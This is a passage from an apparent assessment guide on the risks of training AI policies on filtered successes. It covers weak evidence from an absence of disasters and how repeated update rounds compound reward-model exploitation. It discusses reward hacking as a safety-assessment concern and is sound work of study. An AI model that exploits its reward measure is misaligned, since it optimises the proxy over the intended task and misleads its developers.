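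4. What did the behaviour policy do, and what did it know? The assessor needs to know who or what produced the records, under which instructions and with what information. An absence of disasters is weaker evidence than it looks. If 500 recorded uses of an action contain no disaster, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, by the usual 95% standard. At a loss of 1,000 per disaster, that would cost 6 per use, far more than a success worth 1.

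5. How many times will the developer repeat the update? The ceiling applies to each round separately, so small increases can compound until the policy behaves like a maximizer of the same measure. The assessor should look at the rate of exploits after every round, including any reinforcement learning that follows. Improving the measure between rounds can help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that models exploited the reward model less as it improved from round to round, though the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting from the original model each time was the most robust option, but it left less room for improvement. Zhao and colleagues restarted in this way when they trained on filtered successes, and their models moved away from the original distribution more slowly than with PPO or GRPO, but performed worse than with PPO. Restarting would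 not slow an exact update, because the latest batch of successes defines its target whatever the starting model. The protection comes from incomplete training, so an assessor should check that it survives when the developer trains for longer.
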